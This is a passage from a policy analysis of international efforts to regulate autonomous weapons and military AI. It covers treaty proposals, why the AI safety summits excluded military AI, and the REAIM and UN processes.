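Supporters want a treaty even though every government already accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Pakistan argued that if acknowledging this were enough, states would never have needed the CCW's existing protocols on particular weapons. Human Rights Watch recorded that Austria wanted "clear legally binding rules" because states interpret the current law differently. Serbia said states should regulate the weapons while they are new and not yet in mass use.

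### What a treaty would contain

Most supporters favour a prohibit-and-regulate approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The best-known proposal of this kind is Draft Protocol VI, which would become the sixth protocol to the CCW. Eleven states, including the Philippines, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, put forward the first version in 2022. UNODA lists 14 sponsors of the revised text of May 2023, the original 11 plus Colombia, Palestine and Peru.

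*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), from Argentina and ten other states, centres on meaningful human control, which it defines as the threshold of human judgement and intervention needed to preserve human agency, responsibility and proportionality in decisions on the use of a weapon. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon effectively and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. The first version would have banned developing, possessing, transferring or using a weapon designed to attack without that control.

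But the drafters used "and" to link this condition to a second one, that the weapon's use did not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the text would have allowed a weapon outside human control as long as it broke no existing rule, which would have made the ban nearly pointless. In their 2024 summary for the United Nations, the sponsors said they had improved the wording in 2023. They described a ban on any autonomous weapon that people cannot use with meaningful control, including weapons whose behavior nobody can predict, explain or trace.

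The revised draft has eight articles. Besides observing the prohibitions, governments would have to ensure that people can limit the types of target a weapon attacks, the area and duration of its use, and the scale of force. They would also have to test weapons rigorously and limit the complexity of data processing so that users can understand the results. Other articles cover legal reviews of new weapons, risk reduction and compliance. States would meet regularly to amend the text as technology changes. The sponsors took some of the regulations from a rival proposal led by the United States, so the two camps were closer on the details than on whether to have a treaty.

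The ICRC's recommendations, first published in 2021, are shorter and more concrete. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes confining targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. After the GGE agreed on a looser, non-binding structure in May 2023, the ICRC (2023) said effective rules would need to be "more specific and practical".

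These proposals differ most on whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Fiji and Malawi support such a ban, and Human Rights Watch recorded that an informal group of ten states, including Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and the Philippines, did so in 2021. All ten later sponsored the 2023 version of Draft Protocol VI, yet the articles of the 2022 version contain no such ban and the sponsors' summary of the 2023 revision does not mention one. The sponsors may have left it out to attract more support, but they give no reason in the summary.

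European governments use the same two-part structure for a much narrower ban. France would prohibit weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Finland gave the example of systems that can set their own objectives without any human validation. Few commanders would want a weapon that chooses its own mission, so such a ban would remove very few weapons from any country's arsenal. Draft Protocol VI would cover weapons that armies want, but only if states can agree on how much control is "meaningful".

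Supporters also disagree about where to negotiate. Pakistan and the Philippines want a CCW protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to back one at the November 2026 review conference. Fiji and Malawi prefer the General Assembly, where they think progress would be faster and more states could take part.

### Three weapons under the proposed rules

A warship's last defence against missiles is usually automatic, because the crew may have only seconds to react. The American Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire. In automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Elements of a Treaty* (2020) confirms that the campaign's proposed treaty would apply to existing weapons of this kind.

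Treaty supporters would not ban the gun, however. The crew decides when to activate it, stays beside it and can turn it off. It protects a small area, and an incoming missile is always a military object. On the open sea, the gun would meet every restriction that Pakistan proposed to the United Nations: targets that are military by nature, limits on time and area, human supervision, and no concentration of civilians nearby. In a busy port it might fail the last restriction, and the crew would then have to keep it in a mode that requires human approval.

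The Philippines would go further and leave missile defences out of the category, because they only fire at threats "that are already approaching". That would be simpler, but the exemption would need careful limits, because the Philippines also applies it to anti-aircraft systems and an approaching aircraft may be an airliner. Under a regulated approach, states could let a system engage fast-moving missiles on its own but require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft. Pakistan's wording may be too strict on land. A rule that confined autonomous weapons to areas without civilians could forbid Israel's Iron Dome, which protects civilians by intercepting rockets over towns.

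A munition that hunts for radars, such as the Harpy, is harder to classify. A hostile air-defence radar is military by nature, and few civilian objects emit a similar signal. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply because the munition is aimed at equipment, even though the radar's operators may die. A commander could meet Pakistan's limits by sending the munition over a known military zone for a short time.

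Two things could still make the munition unlawful under these proposals. A radar may stand on the roof of an apartment block, and the munition cannot assess the harm to the people inside, so the commander would have to exclude such areas before launch. More seriously, the draft Protocol VI includes the power to abort in its definition of human control, and Pakistan would require a user to be able to intervene "during all stages of use". A munition that nobody can recall after launch would fail that test however accurate it was. States would have to equip it with a reliable link to its operator or withdraw it. This would put armed forces at a real disadvantage, because enemy jamming can cut such a link, which is one reason they want autonomous munitions.

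A small drone might search a district and attack anyone who matches its target profile, such as the outline of an adult carrying something long and metallic. The ICRC, Fiji and Malawi would ban such a weapon outright. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, her address at the Costa Rican conference, Docherty (2023) said that two types of autonomous weapons pose particular moral and legal problems, those that target people and those that lack meaningful human control.

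Unlike a missile or a radar, a person is not a lawful target by nature. The figure with the metal object may be a rifleman, a farmer with a tool or a soldier about to drop his weapon. Tighter limits on time and place help less than they do with radars, because the person's status can change between the sensor reading and the strike. Pakistan's restrictions would also exclude the drone, without a separate ban, because they allow only objects as targets. The 2022 version of Protocol VI would allow the drone only if it could reliably distinguish civilians and a person kept enough control over it. An army confident in its software would argue that it met both conditions.

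Even an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover a drone that searches for military trucks, because its target profile describes an object, though its strikes would still kill the drivers. Supporters accept this because a military truck is easier to recognise and its crew are usually combatants. It is less clear whether that difference satisfies the argument from dignity, since no one chose those particular people either. Norway has said only that the targeting of humans "raises important questions" for a future instrument.

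### Whether states could draw the lines and check them

The main objection to the content of these proposals is that autonomy is a matter of degree, so any legal line through it will be arbitrary or unclear. China told the United Nations that states should agree on definitions and technical characteristics before writing specific measures and negotiating a treaty. The concern is that without agreed definitions, one government may think the treaty bans a weapon that another believes it can keep.

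Supporters accept that autonomy is a matter of degree; the Philippines itself said that it "exists on a spectrum". But the Philippines, Mexico and Luxembourg argue that negotiations can begin without an exact definition. A technical definition may go out of date quickly, and Mexico warned that an overly specific one would exclude future systems. Supporters prefer to base rules on things a commander can decide: the kind of target, the area, the duration, and who can stop the attack. A rule against targeting people, for example, requires no measure of a weapon's autonomy beyond whether it selects and engages targets itself.

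Proposals from sceptical governments strengthen this reply. In March 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and four others submitted their own draft articles, circulated by the CCW GGE (2023), with "prohibitions and other regulatory measures". China has proposed sorting the weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and considering a treaty ban on the latter, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. These governments evidently think that lines can be drawn, but agreement on where to draw them is still a long way off. The American-led group presented its prohibitions as a way to clarify existing law, so under its approach a state would give up nothing that it could lawfully use today.

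Verifying compliance is the harder problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and the difference may be a software setting that an army could change overnight. No inspector could confirm that the autonomous mode would stay off in wartime. Armed forces are also unlikely to show rivals the code that identifies targets.

Under the 2022 draft from Argentina and ten other states, governments would pass laws against violations, keep registers of autonomous weapons, review new systems and report every year on their compliance. They would meet annually and settle disputes by consultation. The draft did not provide for inspectors. Pakistan would add a duty to investigate suspected violations and provide redress, but each state would run its own investigations, so a government determined to cheat could meet most of these requirements on paper.

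Supporters can reply that much of the law of war also works without inspections, including the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers and the rule against attacking civilians. States still train their forces to obey both, and victims and other governments can cite them when someone breaks them. Violations of some of the proposed rules would also leave evidence. Investigators could find a target profile built to recognise people in a captured drone, and if such weapons were banned outright, they would not need to prove how the army had meant to use it.

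Limits on time, area and human supervision are much harder to check from a weapon's wreckage. Costa Rica wants the decisions of these weapons to be traceable to human decision-makers, which would require armies to record what each system detected and who was supervising it. The army that used the weapon would keep those records, and none of these proposals would require it to share them with anyone outside.

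## The case for keeping military AI off the summit agenda

The hosts of the AI summits said little about why they left out military AI. Bengio's experts wrote that other forums covered autonomous weapons, and three months after Bletchley, British ministers named the GGE as the right one. Politicians and analysts offered further reasons, and some of the case has to be inferred from how governments behaved. The case is that military questions would have driven away China or the United States, that the summits had newer risks to deal with, that armies would not have shown their systems to outsiders, and that autonomous weapons already had a forum.

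### Keeping the rivals in one room

Jones, then an opposition MP, made the practical argument before the Bletchley summit. He saw "little hope of global consensus" on military AI and cited the stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons. He expected that if China came, its tensions with the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy would make the subject too difficult. If China stayed away, he thought governments would probably discuss military AI without reaching a conclusion. On this reasoning, Britain lost little by leaving the subject out.

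Michael Frank made a related point in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary published after the summit by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He noted that the participants seemed to have discussed cyberattacks only as a threat from non-state actors, although many people who work on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worry about China. Frank wrote that it would have been "incongruous" for the conversation to become an argument between rivals after the effort to bring China in. He was writing about hacking and espionage, so applying his point to weapons is an inference. But if the participants avoided even espionage, the absence of weapons looks like part of a wider reluctance to discuss what governments do to one another.

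Later events show how easily China's support could be lost. China joined the Bletchley Declaration, but six months later it did not join the 27 states and the EU that affirmed a ministerial statement at the Seoul AI summit, even though the statement called for no action by armed forces. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in the previous edition of the SIPRI yearbook, call China's reasons unclear. In September 2024 China also declined to endorse the closing document of the second REAIM summit. Although the document listed 20 actions, China's main objection, according to the law and policy website Just Security, was to language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

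Other nuclear powers share China's sensitivity. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Nine states voted against the resolution, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States. As a summit host, Britain would therefore have had its own reasons to keep the most alarming military use of AI off the agenda.

The argument has a serious weakness, however. In February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, China and the United States both endorsed the closing document of the first REAIM summit, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. That entire summit was about military AI, so the subject alone did not keep either government away. The document was easy to accept. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*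 says REAIM texts typically contain "common-sense commitments", such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law. Britain could probably have put a sentence like that into the Bletchley Declaration without losing China's support.

The risk of a walkout is thus a good reason to have kept treaty demands out of the Bletchley text, but not to have left out military AI altogether. Jones also wrote that Britain itself had blocked the UN talks at stages, which weakens its case for citing their deadlock as a reason to keep the subject off the agenda.

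After 2024, leaving out military AI was also no longer enough to secure agreement. Britain and the United States refused to sign the general declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, even though governments there had dealt with weapons in a separate text. Britain cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Bruun and colleagues, while observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's opposition to regulation. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, a draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

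### Risks that no other forum was handling

The British government presented Bletchley as filling a gap left by the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. According to CSIS, these bodies dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or drew their members from advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, belonged to none of them. The three bodies could not bring China and the United States together to discuss what to do if developers lost control of a model.

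Addressing these risks also required a different kind of meeting from weapons talks. A weapons treaty governs what states build and use, but private companies train frontier models, sell them to the public and hold most of the evidence about their dangers. Governments therefore needed the companies to take part, and they needed their own scientists to test the models. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to work on reducing the risks of their most advanced models and to report on their progress. Ten states and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety science, which led to the first official meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes that November. The weapons talks in Geneva seem unlikely to have produced either result. A two-day summit also has to leave some topics out.

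But the organisers also took up biological weapons, which already had a forum under the international convention that has banned them since 1975. They reasonably thought the subject worth discussing again because an AI model might now help an amateur make such a weapon.

Military decision support would have passed the same test. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence and proposes targets was as new in 2023 as one that helps to plan a biological attack, and states had less of a forum for discussing it. UNIDIR points out that until late 2024, multilateral discussions of military AI dealt only with its relation to autonomous weapons. The novelty argument therefore explains why the Bletchley summit left out the Harpy, but not why it left out language models used in military headquarters.

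### Military secrets

Secrecy is one argument for the exclusion, but it is an inference, since no summit host seems to have given it as a reason. The AI safety institutes can learn what a model does only if its developer gives them access. An army that gave outsiders similar access to its targeting software would risk revealing what the software can recognise, and therefore how to fool it. No defence ministry would have handed its systems to a group like the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, whose members were nominated by 30 countries, some of them military rivals.

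Governments are guarded even about information far less sensitive than how their military AI software works. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, even the states that endorsed the closing document agreed to share information about their national oversight of military AI only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

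Secrecy rules out inspections and tests of military systems, but governments can still compare how they train operators or when they require a legal review without revealing any code. The safety report relied on published research, which includes studies of automation bias. It could have included a chapter, written without security clearances, that drew on those studies and examined how commercial models perform on tasks that resemble staff work, such as summarising contradictory reports.

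### Leaving weapons to weapons experts

The case for a division of labour is strongest for autonomous weapons. By the time of Bletchley, the GGE had been meeting for six years. It had lawyers who knew the rules on distinction and proportionality, it included the main arms producers, and states could add a binding protocol to its parent convention. An AI summit could also include the arms producers, but it lacked the GGE's experience, legal expertise and route to a binding protocol.

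Supporters of a treaty had a further reason to prefer the CCW talks in Geneva. Only 28 countries, including Britain, took part at Bletchley, while the CCW has 128 parties. Costa Rica, Pakistan and Sierra Leone belong to the CCW but were not invited to Bletchley. If leaders had settled the main questions about autonomous weapons there, many of the states that had pressed hardest for a treaty would have had no say.

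Britain seems to have taken this division seriously, since it welcomed REAIM in the Bletchley chair's summary and co-hosted the second REAIM summit in 2024. But governments that want no result in any forum can use the same reasoning. In November 2024 Russia opposed the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, partly on the grounds that it would fragment existing processes such as the GGE, where Russia also saw no case for new restrictions.

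Leaving military AI to other forums works only if those forums deal with it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia at the Geneva talks in November 2026 left undecided whether any future rules would be legally binding. Those talks do not cover decision support or most other military uses of AI, which were left to REAIM, a US-led declaration and, later, the General Assembly.

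### The REAIM summits lose signatures

The Netherlands created REAIM partly to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies and researchers, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

| Summit | Closing document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
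| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 on the host's later list | Declined | Declined |

The Seoul document came closest to covering what the AI summits had left out. The states that endorsed it agreed that policy should address AI for decision support in combat operations and for cyber, electronic and information warfare. They also accepted that people must be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. India and Israel took part in the summit but, like China, declined to endorse the document.

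Most of the 85 states at A Coruña did not sign the declaration there. Those that did affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported risk assessments, testing and training. A later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. About two-thirds are European. The only Latin American states are Chile, Ecuador and Panama, and the only African ones are Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which both want a treaty, are missing. REAIM had lost the two leading AI powers without gaining many of the countries that want stricter rules.

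Analysts mostly blame politics outside the summit. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the Trump administration has unsettled America's relationships, so governments hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China sent substantially smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late, during a US-European dispute over Greenland.

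At A Coruña, governments included only two of the five core recommendations made in September 2025 by an expert commission that the first REAIM summit had set up. They left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use in human hands. Nuclear wording had been China's main objection in Seoul, but China did not endorse the A Coruña document even without this demand, so removing a difficult subject doesn't always win back a reluctant government.

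REAIM has survived so far. In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi the following April.

### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first REAIM summit. It set out ten principles. Few states endorsed it at first, and some objected to a passage on AI in nuclear command and control because they thought it treated nuclear weapons as legitimate. American officials removed the passage and issued a new version in November 2023, shortly after the Bletchley summit. Palayer and Bruun report that 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

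This declaration led to more practical work than the REAIM documents did. At a meeting in Washington in March 2024, the endorsing states formed three working groups. The first covered testing, safeguards against errors and ways for people to override a system. The second covered training military personnel and giving them documentation they could audit. The third covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. These groups were the closest military equivalent to cooperation among AI safety institutes, and they show that governments can discuss the safety of military AI without opening their systems to rivals.

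The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security. The suspension shows the weakness of a forum that depends on one government. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the training and support for other countries.

### The General Assembly takes up the rest

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their first resolution on military AI, Resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists the United States among the draft's sponsors. Besides fragmentation, Russia complained of unclear terms and a text that reflected the views of a narrow group of states.

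The resolution led to Guterres's June 2025 report. Only 31 states sent him their views, compared with 73 for his report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on military AI in general than on autonomous weapons. That gives some support to keeping military AI off the summit agenda, since leaders can agree on little if their ministries have not yet decided what they want. The states that replied worried about shorter times for targeting decisions, loss of human control and accidental escalation. Many thought these risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. Guterres urged states to work towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

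In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, which arranged three days of informal exchanges, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China voted in favour. The United States, which had sponsored the previous text, voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The US delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

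The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. Experts explained how armed forces use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding, and participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful.

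Governments came closer to agreement on where to talk next. Just Security reports that most wanted a new UN process and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported the idea. Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where a single state can block a recommendation. Earlier in the year, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, which limited the commission to informal meetings.

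Timing was also a problem for the resolution's sponsors. The First Committee would meet in October, a month before the CCW's parties decided what to do about the GGE, and many governments wanted to know that outcome before committing to another forum. The UN was nevertheless launching a new initiative on military uses of AI that October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) had noted in March that the Security Council had held high-level debates on AI in 2023 and 2025 but had produced no resolution or formal process on its use in war.

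### Which arguments survive

The outcome at A Coruña partly supports Jones's argument. If the United States and China would not endorse a mild text at a summit devoted to military AI, they were unlikely to accept one at a summit about something else. But Jones expected China's participation to be the source of difficulty, and by June 2026 China was present and supporting a new UN process, while the United States was absent. China was willing to talk, though its support may mean little in practice, since Just Security expects it to be cautious about any limits on its own military advantages.

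The American position has weakened the case for leaving out military AI. In 2023 Washington was willing to sign declarations, and the omission may have protected an agreement. By 2026 there was much less agreement to protect. The United States had refused the general declaration in Paris and rejected the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although neither dealt with military AI. It objects to international governance of AI in general, so excluding weapons does little to keep it involved.

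Leaving autonomous weapons to the GGE still makes sense, because only the GGE combines legal expertise with a route to binding rules. The case for leaving decision support to other forums was weak at the time of Bletchley, when REAIM had met once and few states had joined the American declaration. It was most convincing in late 2024, when 63 states supported the Seoul document and the American working groups were under way. Since then, the working groups have lost their sponsor and REAIM has lost both leading powers, so a summit host can no longer assume that somebody else is dealing with the subject.

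Moving military AI to the AI summits would not automatically help, because the same governments attend them. India hosted the New Delhi summit in the same month as the meeting in A Coruña. It had declined the Seoul document and is not on the Spanish list, so it had little reason to put the principles in either document on its own agenda.

The arguments from novelty and secrecy depend less on the great powers. Frontier models still pose risks that require the companies' cooperation, and armies still won't let foreign scientists test their targeting software. But a host could still hold a session on how general-purpose models perform in military planning, using published evidence. The separate weapons declaration in Paris was already an example of one way to limit the diplomatic damage.

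## The case that the exclusion served the leading powers

The reasons for leaving out military AI mostly concern what a summit could achieve. Critics ask who benefited. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK was wrong that Bletchley "explicitly ruled out" the subject, but the charge behind his remark does not need an explicit ban. It runs like this:

1. Whoever convenes a summit chooses which risks count.
2. An agenda about "bad actors" and non-state misuse leaves governments' own conduct unexamined.
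3. The governments that convene the summits are also developing military AI.
4. The risks that their military AI creates for other people therefore drop out.

Campaigners have usually made these points separately, and no government seems to have put the whole argument to a summit host. Egypt has come closest, complaining that some states' hopes of military dominance had slowed progress, but it was referring to the Geneva talks.

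### From the guest list to the missing risks

Complaints about who set the agenda began before the Bletchley summit opened. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations had signed an open letter calling the meeting a closed shop dominated by big technology firms. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. In an accompanying statement, it accused the government of letting "businesses who create and profit from AI systems" set the agenda. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit itself.

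The statement was about automated decisions by British public bodies that expose citizens to error and bias, so it is not direct evidence about weapons. But it made the same kind of complaint, that a government that uses AI on people had decided which of AI's dangers to discuss without inviting the people affected.

The focus on bad actors can lead a summit to treat the same act differently depending on who commits it. If a militia had asked a language model to rank targets for its drones, the Bletchley summit would have counted that as misuse. If the army fighting the militia had asked the same question, none of the summit's categories would clearly have covered it, even if the army checked the answers as carelessly as the militia did.

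The UK Government made a similar distinction in its February 2024 reply to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. It promised that its own military AI would be safe, legal, ethical and responsible, and warned that adversaries might use theirs in ways that were "malign, unsafe and unethical". It may be right about both. But if every government at a summit describes itself this way, they will not discuss any country's armed forces.

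Britain and South Korea, which have both hosted AI summits, are among six countries that Human Rights Watch names as investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The others are China, Israel, Russia and the United States. Of the six, only Russia did not attend Bletchley. In April 2024 the Earl of Minto, a British defence minister, told the Lords that his ministry had some 250 AI projects under way or about to start. It had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

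Few of those projects necessarily involve weapons, and Minto said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. But Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who first proposed the committee, complained that this allowed ministers to make such a statement.

The argument's conclusion is weaker than its premises, because a risk left off one agenda can be on another. States still discussed autonomous weapons in the GGE. Military decision support nearly dropped out of diplomacy, so the critics have a better case on that subject.

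### Power over the agenda and whose word counts

The claim that leaving a subject out can be an exercise of power goes back to *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. They criticised colleagues who measured power by who won open disputes, and argued that people also exercise power when they shape values or procedures so that only issues harmless to themselves come up for decision.

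"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who plans to criticize a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The professor might fear seeming disloyal, expect to be alone in objecting, or assume that colleagues would drop the proposal permanently. An observer who only counted votes would miss both the objection and the reasons for the silence.

A Philippine or Nigerian diplomat could have reasoned the same way at Bletchley. But a professor with no objection to the policy would also have stayed silent. Bachrach and Baratz later accepted that an observer must find a grievance, open or hidden, before concluding that anyone suppressed it. Here the grievance was public, since the Philippines and Nigeria had been pressing for a weapons protocol in Geneva. But there is no sign that they wanted to raise it at Bletchley, and unlike the professor, they could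 raise it elsewhere.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) offers another way to state the complaint. It describes wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women harassed at work did before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed. Fricker adds that prejudice can also keep people from being asked what they know.

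The charge against the summits would be that nobody asked the people most exposed to other countries' military AI for their useful knowledge. West African governments, for example, know a good deal about how weapons reach armed groups. Nigeria attended the Bletchley summit, but Sierra Leone, which later hosted the region's conference on autonomous weapons, did not.

Open talks do not guarantee that every state speaks. Any party to the CCW could attend the Geneva talks in March 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists Russia, the United States, Austria, Pakistan and Brazil among the most frequent speakers, but no African country. African states did make a joint statement, and small delegations may explain the pattern better than prejudice.

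Fricker's idea fits the Bletchley case only loosely. Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and there is no evidence that British officials thought diplomats from Costa Rica or Sierra Leone less credible. The hosts also left out Sweden and New Zealand. Treaty supporters also had the concepts to describe what worried them. "Meaningful human control" had become so familiar that British ministers used the phrase in 2024 to describe their own policy.

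At Bletchley, China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for developing countries to have more of a voice in AI governance, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He also wanted countries to share AI knowledge and open-source models. China is one of the leading developers of autonomous weapons, but giving poorer countries more say over civilian AI would not have restricted its armed forces.

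### Britain as a test case

Britain is the best test of the charge because it hosted the first summit while resisting a weapons treaty. During the Geneva talks in 2023, other delegations argued that voluntary measures were no substitute for a binding instrument. The UK government's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures* answered that the position "should be switched", because a treaty could not replace those measures. Britain wanted states to collect and share good practice in applying existing law. In *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, the campaign group Article 36 described Britain as "currently opposed to a new treaty".

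The House of Lords committee spent most of that year examining the policy and heard 35 witnesses. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the committee's members all came from the core of the political and military establishment. Even so, the committee concluded on 1 December 2023 that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It found it "surprising" that ministers wanted to confine the subject to the GGE, given that a year of talks there had produced no substantive results.

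The committee called for swift agreement on "an effective international instrument" and said that states should prohibit weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), leaves open whether the outcome should be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law, so Drone Wars UK overstated the committee's position when it presented this as unequivocal support for a treaty.

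Within a month of the summit, the parliamentary committee also urged ministers in the host government to apply the Bletchley principles to defence, which the summit had left out.

In their reply, ministers refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and their explanation is the critics' most useful evidence. They wrote that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems, and that this "represents a threat to UK Defence interests". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* interpreted this to mean that any treaty outlawing these weapons would be a threat.

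That passage describes the threat as the use of a definition as a step towards a ban, but such a step would hardly be a threat if the ban itself were harmless. Minto largely confirmed that the government saw a ban as harmful when he told the Lords in April 2024 that the government did not support swift agreement on an international instrument because it "would be a gift to our adversaries".

The argument behind this is that unscrupulous states would sign a treaty and ignore it, or use its wording against states that obey it. Some peers agreed. The Earl of Erroll pointed to the convention on cluster munitions, which Britain joined and several serious military powers did not. Earl Attlee thought that a country fighting for survival, with its drones jammed, would have to let them attack autonomously if no treaty forbade it. Ministers also worried that a ban based on what a system could do might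 cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously.

These concerns are real, but they are hard to reconcile with Britain's 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, in which the government said it saw no gap in humanitarian law for new rules to fill. If existing law already forbids every irresponsible use, a treaty that repeated it would add few constraints on an army that meant to comply. A treaty would harm Britain's interests only if it banned something Britain might want to do, or if its terms were vague enough for others to claim that it did. When Clement-Jones asked Minto how new law would threaten defence interests, Minto said there was no time to answer all his questions and promised to write.

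The Labour government elected in July 2024 has kept mostly to the same course. That September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that AI was "being deployed for military use without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* compares the speech with what followed. At UN talks in New York in May 2025, Britain helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the best chance of an outcome. Article 36 believes the aim was to stop states discussing autonomous weapons outside Geneva. But that September, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate there, and Britain did not join them.

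Two months later, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty defended the CCW as "inclusive, expert and consensus based" in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He argued that an agreement among all the main military powers would have the most effect. Critics suspect that reluctant governments like consensus because it gives each of them a veto.

This evidence shows that Britain had a motive for keeping autonomous weapons out of a leaders' declaration, but not that the motive shaped the Bletchley agenda. Ministers could have feared that a sentence on military AI, signed by 28 governments, would become the first step towards a ban. They had that fear about a definition, even though a definition is not binding. The declaration was not binding either, so a paragraph on military AI would have posed little direct threat to British forces.

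However, in the same month as the summit, Britain supported a UN resolution on the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, as Drone Wars UK acknowledges. A government determined to keep the topic out of international declarations would probably not have done so.

### What treaty supporters did at the summits

The critics also have to explain why governments they mean to defend endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, knowing that military AI was missing. Nigeria and the Philippines, both sponsors of the draft protocol on autonomous weapons, endorsed it. So did Brazil and Chile, which with Austria had recommended negotiations on a binding instrument as early as 2018, according to Human Rights Watch.

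There seems to be no public record of any of these governments asking a host to put military AI on an AI summit's agenda. The Bletchley chair's summary reports that participants mentioned military use without naming them, so one of these governments may have brought it up. Baroness Hodgson, a British peer, expressed the clearest wish on record for a future summit to cover weapons.

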